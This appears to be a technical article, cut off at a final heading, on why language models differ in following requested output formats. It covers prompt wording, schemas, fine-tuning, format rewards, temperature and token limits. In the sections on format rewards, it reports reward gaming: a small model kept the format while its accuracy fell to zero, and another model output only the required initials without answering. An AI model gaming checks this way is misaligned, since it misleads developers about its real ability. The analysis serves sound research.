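Anyone writing paraphrases for this kind of test should first list every requirement, including the type of each field, and then check each paraphrase against the list. It would be even better to put the same schema in every prompt and reword only the text around it.

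### How many wordings are enough?

Mistral stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% under all four prompts, but four prompts aren't many. Suppose a model fails under a share $q$ of all reasonable wordings. The chance that $k$ randomly chosen wordings include no failure is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $q$ that we can't rule out at the usual confidence level:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a model follows the format on every wording tested, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate across all wordings is 53% with four wordings, 26% with ten and 14% with 20. So a model that succeeds on all four prompts could still fail on half of all wordings. The calculation assumes that the wordings are a random sample, but a few prompts written by the same two people are probably more alike than a random sample would be.

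How steady a model appears across prompt wordings also depends on what the scorer checks. LFM2's rate of extractable JSON barely moved, but the share of its replies that met the requirements for all three fields ranged from 9.0% under paraphrase 3 to 26.0% under the base prompt. Granite's share ranged from 12.0% to 34.6%. Mistral was steady by this measure too, staying between 40.8% and 43.5%.

One of the paper's other measures, "execution agreement", is unreliable. Maiti and Chowdhury define it as the share of items for which both replies met all the requirements. They report 69.6% for Mistral on the base prompt and paraphrase 1, but only about 43% of its replies to each prompt met the requirements, so the figure must also include pairs in which both replies failed.

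### Almost no reply was JSON alone

All four prompts banned text outside the JSON object. Falcon3 never returned JSON alone under any of them, even though a program could extract an object from at least 95% of its replies. Each of the other seven models returned JSON alone at a rate between 12.6% and 15.4% under the wording that worked best for it.

Those rates are unusually similar for seven models from different developers, which suggests a shared cause in the set-up. For example, the models may have continued writing after the closing brace until they reached the limit of 150 tokens. The limit could also have affected the extractable rates. An object with these three short fields fits comfortably within 150 tokens, but a model that opened with a long explanation could have run out of tokens before finishing the object. Maiti and Chowdhury don't report how many replies reached the limit.

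A second test used the same versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, compressed to run on a small desktop computer, and got very different results under strict scoring. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) gave both models 30 extraction tasks at temperature 0, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A reply passed only if all of it parsed as JSON and its fields passed simple checks. Commey also asked the models 30 questions that they had to answer from a supplied text, with citation markers. The table shows passes out of 30.

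| Prompt | Llama 3, JSON | Qwen2.5, JSON | Llama 3, citations | Qwen2.5, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 4 | 19 | 26 |
| Baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions | 0 | 4 | 19 | 24 |
| Baseline plus general rules after the task | 2 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Baseline plus a full set of standing instructions | 28 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Baseline plus guidance to keep to the requested format | 29 | 25 | 16 | 21 |

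Llama 3 went from 0 to 29 out of 30 without any change to the model. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0% to 11% and 83% to 99%, so the improvement is clear even in this small sample. The general rules helped Qwen2.5 much more than Llama 3, and a comparison using only that prompt would have found a gap of 67 points.

Each of these prompts adds instructions to a deliberately simple baseline, so they aren't paraphrases. Commey acknowledges that a better baseline might have reduced the effect. Commey also wrote the prompts, the checks and the tasks, which came from templates. The result is still useful because many real prompts resemble the baseline, and people can easily mistake a low score under one of them for a limit of the model.

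The last two columns show that the general rules that helped Qwen2.5 with JSON also hurt it on the citation task, where its passes fell from 26 to 9. A developer who adopts a stronger prompt for one format should therefore retest every other task that uses the prompt.

### Rewording can push a whole panel into prose

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested whether five small models kept to a format when the content of a request was rewritten. They started from 150 queries and wrote five variants of each, some with different words or sentence structure and some with added detail. They used temperature 0, so random sampling didn't cause the changes in output.

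When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, many variants led the models to reply in conversational prose instead. Only about 22% of replies to these variants contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% or so as falling entirely outside the set of possible answers. Because these two groups cover every reply, either the models never gave a wrong but permitted label, or the 78% includes some replies that did.

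This result suggests that wording matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about gaps between models. Liu and Meng found that the type of task predicted the collapse better than the choice of model. How much of the collapse was a failure to follow instructions also depends on the rewritten prompts. If a variant no longer clearly asked for a bare label, a prose reply was reasonable.

### The same words in a different place

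The layout of a prompt can also affect models differently. *Prompt Design at Scale*, the July 2026 study of prompts with many rules, presented the same essay rules in four layouts: plain lines, Markdown, flowing prose and a table. The rules covered details such as the exact closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and words to avoid.

With 40 rules, changing the layout from plain lines lowered the share of rules that Gemini Flash followed by 18.1 points in one case. For the other four models, the share changed by no more than about 2.5 points when the rules were written as prose or put in a table. With 80 rules, Gemini Flash lost 10.7 points with prose and 15.0 with a table. *Prompt Design at Scale* examined these failures and found that many of the visible replies contained no essay, only the end of what seemed to be the model's hidden check of the rules. Gemini Flash may therefore have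 read the rules correctly but put the wrong text in its reply. It's unclear why prose and tables triggered this.

The study also moved the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. With 160 rules, the share followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, with no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A benchmark that always puts its format instructions in the same place will therefore favor some models slightly.

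When a request includes a schema, the schema's text is part of the wording too, because each field can have a description. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) studied how much models rely on these descriptions. The models sorted 48 workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so they needed the definitions to do better than chance. Lin moved the same definitions between the system prompt, the user's message and the schema. The study tested ten configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. This table shows four of the configurations without reasoning.

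| Model | Definitions in system prompt | In user's message | In schema | Correct in system prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 68.3% | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 7.1% |

In the last column, Haiku's 7.1% is far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it was mostly following the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 largely ignored them. Only these two models did noticeably worse when the schema was the only source of definitions, which fits the idea that they give schema text less weight.

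Lin measured label accuracy rather than JSON validity, so these figures aren't compliance rates. The sample is also small, and GPT-4.1's 12.5-point loss from using the schema amounts to six of 48 messages. But the conflict test is a good reason to check that a prompt and its schema agree. If a prompt limits a summary to 40 characters and an old field description allows 80, two models could follow different instructions and both seem at fault.

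Adding a field to the schema could raise accuracy more than moving the definitions out of it. When Lin kept the definitions in the schema but required a written explanation before the label, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in all five reported configurations. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1% to 97.9%. A schema that puts the label first can therefore make a model seem worse at the task than it is.

### Choosing a different format

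Asking for a different format changes the prompt more than rewording the request does. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open models to extract names and other details from text and return them in each of three formats: JSON, XML and simple name-value pairs. They used seven standard test sets and measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses items or adds wrong ones. The choice of format changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the test set.

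A new format also needs a new instruction, so a comparison like this can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the wording. In *Lost in Formatting*, Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) avoided this problem by training eight open models on each of six formats. The prompts then needed no instructions, and for most test sets they contained only the text to analyze.

The format still mattered, though no format was best on all texts. On a set of medical texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.0 when it listed the names it found as pairs and 89.7 when it copied the text and labeled every word. These texts were long, with about 19 names each, and models that wrote lists tended to miss names or repeat the same one until they ran out of space. On short texts with one item to find, most models scored higher with lists.

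JSON is a sensible first choice if the only concern is whether a program can parse the reply. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness* (2025) compared JSON, YAML and XML in small models that extracted information from clinical notes, and JSON was consistently the easiest to parse. For accuracy, Lepagnol and colleagues recommend testing the candidate formats on a small sample of the data and choosing one for each combination of model and task.

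### What examples add

None of Maiti and Chowdhury's prompts included an example of a correct reply. One example would have shown Qwen2.5 the square brackets, whatever words the prompt used for the field. Earlier results suggest that examples can help. Haiku produced fewer code fences when Verma added examples, and the Arabic closing phrase became common only when the examples included reasoning. But neither result shows how much examples add to a complete written instruction.

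*The Format Tax* uses prompts that always describe the task, and it varies independently whether they include a formal description of the format and a set of worked examples. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the description and the examples. Comparing prompts that have only the description with prompts that have both shows what the examples add. Repeating that comparison with several wordings would also show whether examples make a model less sensitive to phrasing, a benefit that would be more valuable than a higher score on one prompt.

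### Can prompting turn a weak follower into a strong one?

Rewording the prompt can remove most of the gap, at least for a particular format, so Alhumud and colleagues' claim that it can't is too strong. In Maiti and Chowdhury's test, the gap between the best and worst model was between 60 and 84 points when all eight received the same prompt. If each model instead gets whichever of the four existing wordings suits it best, the rates of extractable JSON run from 88.6% to 99.2%, a gap of less than 11 points. Commey's results suggest the same under strict scoring.

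Some evidence supports the claim. Falcon3 broke the ban on extra text in all 48,000 of its replies, so none of the four wordings made a difference. Mistral and Hermes 3 did well with all four, which suggests that tolerance for different wordings is a property of the model. But Falcon3's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also rarely returned JSON alone in that test, and both could do so nearly every time with Commey's best prompts. Nobody seems to have tried those prompts on Falcon3.

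A broader version of the claim may still be right. The instructions that raised Qwen2.5's passes on JSON from 4 to 30 also lowered its passes on citations from 26 to 16, so they didn't make it better at following instructions in general. Prompting can often fix one format for one model, but the fix may not carry over to other formats or models.

It's harder to find a prompt that works reliably across models or formats. Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the largest improvement in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* They measured ChatGPT's performance with several ways of enclosing an answer, then used prompting and further training to reduce the variance in performance between them from 235.33 to 0.71, which lowers the standard deviation from about 15 points to less than one. The result covers one model and one family of formats, and because the remedies included training, it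 isn't evidence that better prompts alone would have the same effect.

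## Testing whether training is the cause

A better prompt can remove most of the gap for one format, but that doesn't explain why Mistral handled all four of Maiti and Chowdhury's wordings while Llama 3 failed on two. The models were trained differently, which could matter in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little practice with formats | Practice raises compliance a lot, even on formats the model didn't practice |
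| Practice that rewarded a competing style, such as Markdown or visible reasoning | The model can produce the format but tends to write something else, and more training in the other style lowers compliance |
| Size or general ability | Larger models comply more often after the same training, and practice helps small models less |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. The best test is to change one model's training and measure how often it follows the format before and after.

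### Why finished models can't settle it

In Verma's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened every first attempt with a code fence and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used one. Training is an obvious possible cause, but the two models probably also differ in size, and their training may differ at every stage. Outsiders can't vary these factors one at a time.

Such a comparison can easily mislead when constrained decoding contributes to one model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4o scored 100% on the company's test of complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored under 40%. According to OpenAI, training the new model to understand complicated schemas got it to 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

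So enforcement added 7 points. Schema training could have added anything up to 93 points, because OpenAI doesn't report the same model's score without that training. The older model's score can't be used instead, because much else changed between the two models.

### Practice with schemas

The clearest evidence for the practice explanation comes from *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026), which fine-tuned four small open models, continuing their training on 18,560 examples of correct replies. Each example contained a report, a schema and the matching JSON object. *STAGE* then tested the models on 851 new examples of the same kind, using lenient scoring, and on DeepJSONEval, an existing benchmark with more deeply nested schemas.

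| Model | Similar tasks, before | Similar tasks, after | DeepJSONEval format score, before | DeepJSONEval format score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.2% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 47.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.6% | 93.4% | 2.3% | 38.0% |

On tasks like those in the training data, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 70 points to 5. On DeepJSONEval, it shrank only from 89 points to 55. Training can therefore remove nearly all of the gap on the kind of task trained on, and some of it on other tasks.

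The two 3-billion-parameter models received the same extra training but ended up 31 points apart on DeepJSONEval. Size can't explain that gap, so it must come from another difference between the models, most likely their earlier training.

The training also helped on real documents. On 194 documents such as tax forms and regulatory filings, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose from 78.0% to 84.9%, but by less than two percentage points at temperature 0. On 74 invoices for political advertising, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 49.3% to 94.6%.

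### Prompting against fine-tuning

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on car warranty claims. The models read a description of a fault and had to name the repair in a single line that began with a fixed phrase. The researchers checked 200 replies from each setup.

| Model | Format instruction | Fine-tuned | Followed the format | Contained a usable answer |
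|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | no | no | 0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | yes | no | 6.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-Instruct 7B | yes | no | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | no | yes | 100% | 100% |

The DeepSeek model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason in the style of its larger R1 model. An explicit instruction barely improved its format compliance, but fine-tuning on the company's past claims raised compliance to 100%. With 200 replies, the 95% Wilson interval for that figure has a lower bound of 98%.

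But according to the researchers' description of the set-ups, the fine-tuned model got no format instruction. It had learned to reply in that one form by default, which is different from learning to follow a requested format. It might well give the fixed phrase even if asked for JSON. This doesn't matter for a company that needs only one format.

Mo and colleagues conclude that prompting gives only weak control over structure. That conclusion is hard to generalize because, in their own table, the same instruction worked 86.5% of the time for Qwen. They also tried only one wording of the instruction.

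### How a format reward changes a model

Fine-tuning shows a model correct replies. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). With a format reward, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. A program gives each reply a reward of 1 if it follows the format and 0 if it doesn't.
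3. The software compares each reply's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero.

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in replies with a positive $\hat{R}_i$ become more likely and those in replies with a negative one become less likely.

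Suppose two of the eight replies follow the format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each valid reply scores +1.73 and each invalid one −0.58. If only one reply is valid, it scores +2.65, so training reinforces a valid reply more strongly when valid replies are rarer.

Every token in a reply gets the same score, including tokens unrelated to the format. But when a token consistently separates valid replies from invalid ones across many groups, training pushes its probability in the same direction each time. If valid replies open with a brace and invalid ones with a code fence, the model gradually becomes more likely to open with a brace.

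Two terms keep the changes small. For each token, the method maximizes

$$\min\left(r\hat{R}_i,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{R}_i\right) - \beta D$$

where $r$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model gains nothing more from raising a good token's probability once it is 20% higher. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that.

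If all eight replies fail, they all have the same reward and every $\hat{R}_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the format reward. This is why GRPO works best on formats a model already gets right occasionally. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found a similar limit for correct answers. GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, but it didn't enlarge the set of problems the model could ever solve.

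### Four sizes and five templates

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Their method, CRAFT, teaches a model to answer questions from a set of documents and to put each part of its reply inside named tags. They tried five templates that required different parts. The table shows compliance before and after training, averaged over three sets of questions.

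| Parts of the reply | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, sources, reasoning, answer | 0.0% → 25.0% | 0.1% → 91.9% | 13.3% → 96.3% | 94.1% → 99.0% |
| Sources, reasoning, answer | 1.1% → 95.8% | 2.1% → 87.5% | 50.3% → 99.3% | 99.2% → 99.6% |
| Plan, reasoning, answer | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 96.3% | 6.4% → 15.6% | 94.4% → 98.5% |
| Reasoning, answer | 1.0% → 99.5% | 1.2% → 94.2% | 15.6% → 98.8% | 61.7% → 98.6% |
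| Answer only | 9.0% → 100% | 0.8% → 100% | 41.6% → 100% | 15.4% → 100% |

The effect of training is much clearer within one model size than across sizes. On every template, the 1.5B model complied at most 2.1% of the time before training and at least 87.5% of the time afterwards. After training, the 7B models reached 98.5% to 99.6% on the four longer templates, but it would be a mistake to compare them with the small models before training, because the 7B model was already above 94% on three of those templates.

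Qwen had already post-trained all of these models, so the low starting rates come from models that had learned to follow instructions to some degree.

The exception is the template with a plan, reasoning and an answer, which the 0.5B model never followed after training and the 3B model rarely did. The 0.5B model's starting rate of 0.03% could explain its result. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight replies contains a valid reply, so with 64 groups per update, a useful group appears once every six or seven updates. At 1.0%, the model's rate for the reasoning and answer template, about five groups in every update would be useful.

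However, a low starting rate can't be the whole explanation. The 1.5B model started at 0.05% on the longest template and still reached 91.9%, while the 3B model started much higher, at 6.4%, on the template where it ended at 15.6%.

Some of the low figures may instead come from a mismatch between two format checks. At the end of training on the longest template, the 0.5B model's average format reward was 0.97, but its measured compliance was 25.0%. The reward required all the tags in the right order, which would allow extra text around them. Liu and colleagues list text continuing after the answer as a format failure, so the final check was probably stricter. If so, the 0.5B model may have learned what it was rewarded for.

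### Valid but wrong

During training, the 0.5B model learned to follow the reasoning and answer template, and afterward it did so 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy on the three question sets, which had ranged from 0.4% to 4.9% before training, fell to zero on all three.

GRPO scores each reply relative to the average of its group, which helps explain this. Suppose a correct, valid reply earns 2, a wrong but valid one earns 1, and an invalid one earns 0. If a group has one correct reply, two valid but wrong ones and five invalid ones, the mean is 0.5. The two wrong replies are above average, so training makes replies like them more likely. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes this problem and tests a version of GRPO that calculates its statistics from valid replies only and penalizes invalid ones separately.

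In principle, the problem corrects itself once all the replies are valid, because the wrong ones then score below average whenever at least one is correct. But a model that almost never answers correctly rarely gets that signal. CRAFT also rewarded replies that another language model judged to be consistent and supported by the documents, and the 0.5B model's wrong answers passed the judging model's final check 85% to 92% of the time.

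Accuracy can also improve even when a model rarely follows the format. On the plan, reasoning and answer template, the 3B model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 38.5% to 53.1%, but only 9.6% of its replies to those questions followed the format. Training can evidently change one of these abilities without the other.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company trained its own model, reports a more blatant case. The developers rewarded replies that passed automatic checks of the user's constraints. Scores rose quickly while the replies got much shorter. In one example, the model output only the initials the prompt required and did not answer the question.

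### Giving credit for part of a schema

A yes-or-no reward works poorly for complicated schemas, because a model may never get one completely right. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used a validator that gives partial credit, based on the proportion of a reply's tokens that are correct. If the JSON breaks partway through, the validator splits the reply at the error and still scores what it can. Two invalid replies can then earn different rewards, so the model can learn even when every reply fails.

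They trained two Llama models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and tested them on 3,746 schemas kept out of training. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on examples.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o, a far more capable model overall, scored 61.1% on the same test, lower than a 3B model with the right training. This is good evidence that general ability isn't enough.

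The largest gain was on copying strings full of special characters into a JSON object, where the 8B model went from 12.0% to 69.9%. Fine-tuning alone raised its score to 60.6%, so most of the improvement didn't need reinforcement learning.

Three confounds could each account for part of the difference in results between the two kinds of training. Lu and colleagues struggled to collect enough valid examples of complex objects for fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning also used a second source of reward and taught the model to reason about the structure as it wrote.

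Other work on rewards suggests that models improve mainly on whatever the reward measures. When *RL-Struct* (2025) removed the reward for valid JSON, syntax errors rose sharply, and when it removed the reward for structure, replies started to miss required fields. *SO-Bench* (2025) multiplied a model's reward for correct fields by 0.8 if its reply broke the schema. This penalty significantly raised schema compliance but only slightly improved field accuracy.

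### Signs of a competing style

The 7B model in the CRAFT study provides some of the best evidence that habit matters. Before training, it followed the longest template, which has four pairs of tags, 94.1% of the time. When it only had to put an answer inside one pair of tags, it complied 15.4% of the time, and it usually failed by giving the answer without tags. Inability is unlikely to explain this, since the model could produce four pairs. It probably had a habit of answering short questions with short answers.

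Ahn and colleagues ran a more direct test, though they meant it to compare training data. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B with identical settings on three other datasets, all containing JSON. Each dataset made the model worse at following schemas.

| Training data | Change in schema compliance |
|---|---|
| Reports and objects built from spreadsheets (their own data) | +7.1 points |
| Objects and short reports that Qwen3-4B wrote from existing schemas | −6.8 points |
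| Data extracted from web pages | −16.2 points |
| Calls to software functions | −47.9 points |

The model trained on function calls still wrote readable JSON at least 96.9% of the time, but about a fifth of its field names weren't in the schema. It seems to have learned a different kind of JSON. Practice writing a notation is therefore different from practice following a schema, and the wrong kind of practice can make a model much worse at following one. The test set came from the same source as the researchers' own training data, which exaggerates that data's advantage but doesn't explain why training on the other three datasets made the model worse than no training.

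Some training rewards a format that other users won't want. *Chart-RL* (2026) trains models to read charts and gives a format reward of 1 only if the reply has its reasoning in one set of tags and its answer, as JSON, in another. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) uses a similar yes-or-no check. A bare JSON object, which is the format required in the watch example, earns no format reward under either rule. Neither paper shows that models trained this way later fail to produce bare JSON when it's required, but this would be worth checking.

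### Can preference training teach Markdown?

Preference training could accidentally teach a model a style that conflicts with the requested format. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chat model to score well with the reward model. If people tend to choose replies with headings, bold text and lists, the reward model may score such replies higher, and the chat model may learn to add those features even when the prompt asks for plain data.

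The closest evidence is about reply length rather than Markdown. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies and no separate reward model. The data was meant to teach instruction following, but the model's instruction-following scores didn't improve, and its replies became about 1.5 times as long.

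This shows that preference training can change a model's style without making it more compliant. To show that preference training causes code fences or stray Markdown, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same preference data, with the formatting differences removed for one copy, and then ask both for bare JSON.

### Does reasoning training weaken format-following?

Several comparisons suggest that training a model to reason can make it worse at following a format. The DeepSeek model in the claims study kept writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt banned explanations and reasoning. The reasoning versions of models in *FIREBENCH* also had lower format scores, although two of the three differences were tiny.

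Ahn and colleagues found the largest difference. Qwen3-4B followed the schema 91.2% of the time with its reasoning turned off, compared with 19.0% for a separate reasoning version of the model. But they limited each reply to 3,100 tokens, and the correct JSON took about 1,000 on average. The reasoning version returned no readable JSON in 70.4% of cases, probably because it often ran out of tokens.

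DeepJSONEval supports this explanation. Its objects are much shorter, averaging about 124 tokens, and the reasoning version scored 80.0% on format, only 11 points behind. Some of that difference may be real, but most of the 72-point gap on the longer task probably doesn't reflect willingness or ability to follow the format. The claims study may have had the same problem, since one of its printed failures reaches the right repair and then stops mid-sentence.

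Compliance rose in two other studies. CRAFT trained models to write out their reasoning and rewarded the format at the same time. The 7B model's compliance with the reasoning and answer template rose from 61.7% to 98.6%. Lu and colleagues had their models write reasoning as comments inside the JSON object, and compliance with the schemas rose. Their validator ignored the comments, but standard JSON doesn't allow them, so a strict parser would reject those replies.

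Reasoning and format-following therefore seem compatible when training rewards both. A model is more likely to break the format when the reward covers only the final answer, because nothing then discourages it from putting its reasoning where the user asked for data.

### How much does size matter?

Model size affects compliance before any extra training. On four of CRAFT's five templates, compliance rose with each step up in size, and the increase from 3B to 7B was often very large. These models come from one family, so comparing them is a fairer test of size than comparing models from different companies.

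After training, model size had much less effect on format following. All four models followed the answer-only template 100% of the time, and the smallest model followed the reasoning and answer template slightly more often than the largest. The 0.5B model could follow the format but lacked the ability to answer the questions.

Model size matters more when the format is unfamiliar. The two Llama models that Ahn and colleagues trained scored less than two points apart on familiar tasks but 24 points apart on DeepJSONEval. A small model can apparently learn a specific format about as well as a larger one, but it has more trouble applying what it learned to new schemas.

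### Following one model through its training

Most of these experiments add a stage of training to a finished model. They show that training can create or remove a gap, but not which stage created the gaps between the models people use. For example, preference training may have weakened a model's format-following, or the developer may never have trained the model to follow formats.

Testing whether training is the cause requires running the same format test on one model after each training stage. This is possible for open families such as Olmo 3, whose developer releases the weights from intermediate stages. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because it did worst of the eight models on Maiti and Chowdhury's base prompt. Running their four prompts on each set of weights would show whether its compliance was low from the start or fell during training.

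## Testing whether sampling settings or the hosting service are the cause

Training shapes a model's weights, so if the same weights produce the right format in one set-up but not in another, something other than training caused the difference. One way to test for this is to change a single setting, such as the temperature, while keeping the model, prompt and host (the company or program that runs the model) the same. The other is to send the same requests to the same model on several hosts.

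### Why a lower temperature can lower compliance

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more compliant with the format. The invented model from earlier opened 60% of its replies with a code fence, 30% with a brace and 10% with "Here is". If those are its rates at temperature 1, its rates at other temperatures are as follows.

| Temperature | Code fence | Brace | "Here is" |
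|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 to get cleaner JSON therefore cuts this model's highest possible compliance rate from 30% to 3%. The same change would have helped if the brace had been the most likely opening.

A high temperature causes a different problem. It makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often, and a single one can break the format. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Then 81% of 212-token replies keep the format, but only 67% of 398-token replies do. Formats that need long replies should therefore start to fail at lower temperatures than those that need short ones.

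### Measured effects of temperature

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models at three temperatures with the same serving software. The models answered school mathematics problems (median reply 212 tokens) and harder multiple-choice questions (median reply 398 tokens). The prompts asked for a closing sentence such as "The final answer is 26". The table shows, for six of the models, the share of 150 replies that contained that sentence in exactly the required form.

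| Model | Mathematics, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Multiple choice, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 87% | 45% | 79% | 63% | 13% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 68% | 68% | 59% | 93% | 91% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 93% | 93% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 45% | 47% | 82% | 83% | 78% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 22% | 21% | 87% | 85% | 83% |

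Temperature can create a large gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the 13 models' scores spanned 42 points at temperature 0.7 and 82 points at 1.3. Most of the models that fell behind were producing incoherent text. At 1.3, 86% of Llama 3.1's replies hit the token limit. La Rosa had another model inspect eight of them, and all eight had degenerated into strings of unrelated words.

But 1.3 is above the usual defaults, which La Rosa puts at 0.6 to 1.0. Within that range, most models' rates changed by only a few points. Temperature also barely changed the gap between the Qwen3 models on mathematics. The low scorers tended to put the answer in bold, which the strict pattern didn't accept, and they did this about equally often at every temperature.

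Post-training also affects how much temperature matters. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model and differ only in post-training, yet Llama's rate on the multiple-choice questions fell about twice as much as Hermes's.

There is less evidence for JSON. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models 14 tasks with schemas. At temperature 0, the models produced valid objects for 11 to 14 of the tasks. Chavan then took three samples at each of three temperatures and reports that the failures, such as prices written as strings, were stable. The paper doesn't give the rate at each temperature, so modest changes with temperature remain possible.

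*3DCodeBench* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, and measured how often the 3D modeling code it wrote ran. The rate was 68% to 69% at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1, and dropped clearly only at 2. Writing code that runs isn't quite the same as following a requested format, but both depend on exact syntax.

Besides applying a temperature, most software discards unlikely tokens before it draws one, and the rule it uses can determine whether the model follows a format. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compared such rules on a Qwen3.5-9B agent that fixes software bugs. At temperature 1, every rule gave similar results. At temperature 2, agents using top-p, a common rule that keeps the likeliest tokens up to a set total probability, wrote three to five malformed commands in their first few turns and never submitted a fix. Agents using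 a rule called top-nσ wrote 0.07 malformed commands per task and always submitted a fix. Top-p keeps more tokens as the temperature rises, while top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

### Token limits

A limit on reply length can break a format that the model was following correctly. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) gave two older models 100 JSON tasks and set each limit 10% above the length of a reference answer. Gemma 2 2B produced valid JSON once and Llama 2 7B twice, mainly because the models added spaces and line breaks to make the JSON readable and ran out of tokens before the closing brace. Even ordinary constrained decoding produced valid JSON only 1% to 36% of the time, because it blocks invalid tokens but doesn't ensure that the JSON is complete before the limit.

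People can set a tight token limit by accident, because a limit that is generous for one model can be tight for another. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens for the multiple-choice questions. At temperature 0.7, OLMo 3 7B reached the limit in 47% of its replies and Qwen2.5 7B in 2%. OLMo's compliance rate for the closing sentence was 56%, the lowest of the 13 models. Much of that shortfall probably occurred because its long reasoning used up the limit, not because it had trouble with the sentence.

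A cutoff is harder to notice when hidden reasoning uses up the token limit. He, Wen and colleagues describe an early run in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) in which a small token limit cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look badly degraded. They raised the limit before collecting their published results. Someone who didn't know the model was strong might not have looked for the mistake.

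### Why models can't always have identical settings

Giving every model the same settings is the obvious way to remove these effects, but some services don't allow it. This was the case for five of the nine models in Verma's test. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 when its models reason on its own service, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. *3DCodeBench* reports that Google warns against temperatures below 1.

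Temperatures can also differ when left unspecified, because the defaults vary. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 in the configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in the serving program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation.

A reasonable compromise is to run every model in the panel at its recommended settings, then choose one shared temperature and rerun the models that accept it. If the gap is about the same both times, temperature probably isn't causing it.

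### The Kimi K2 case

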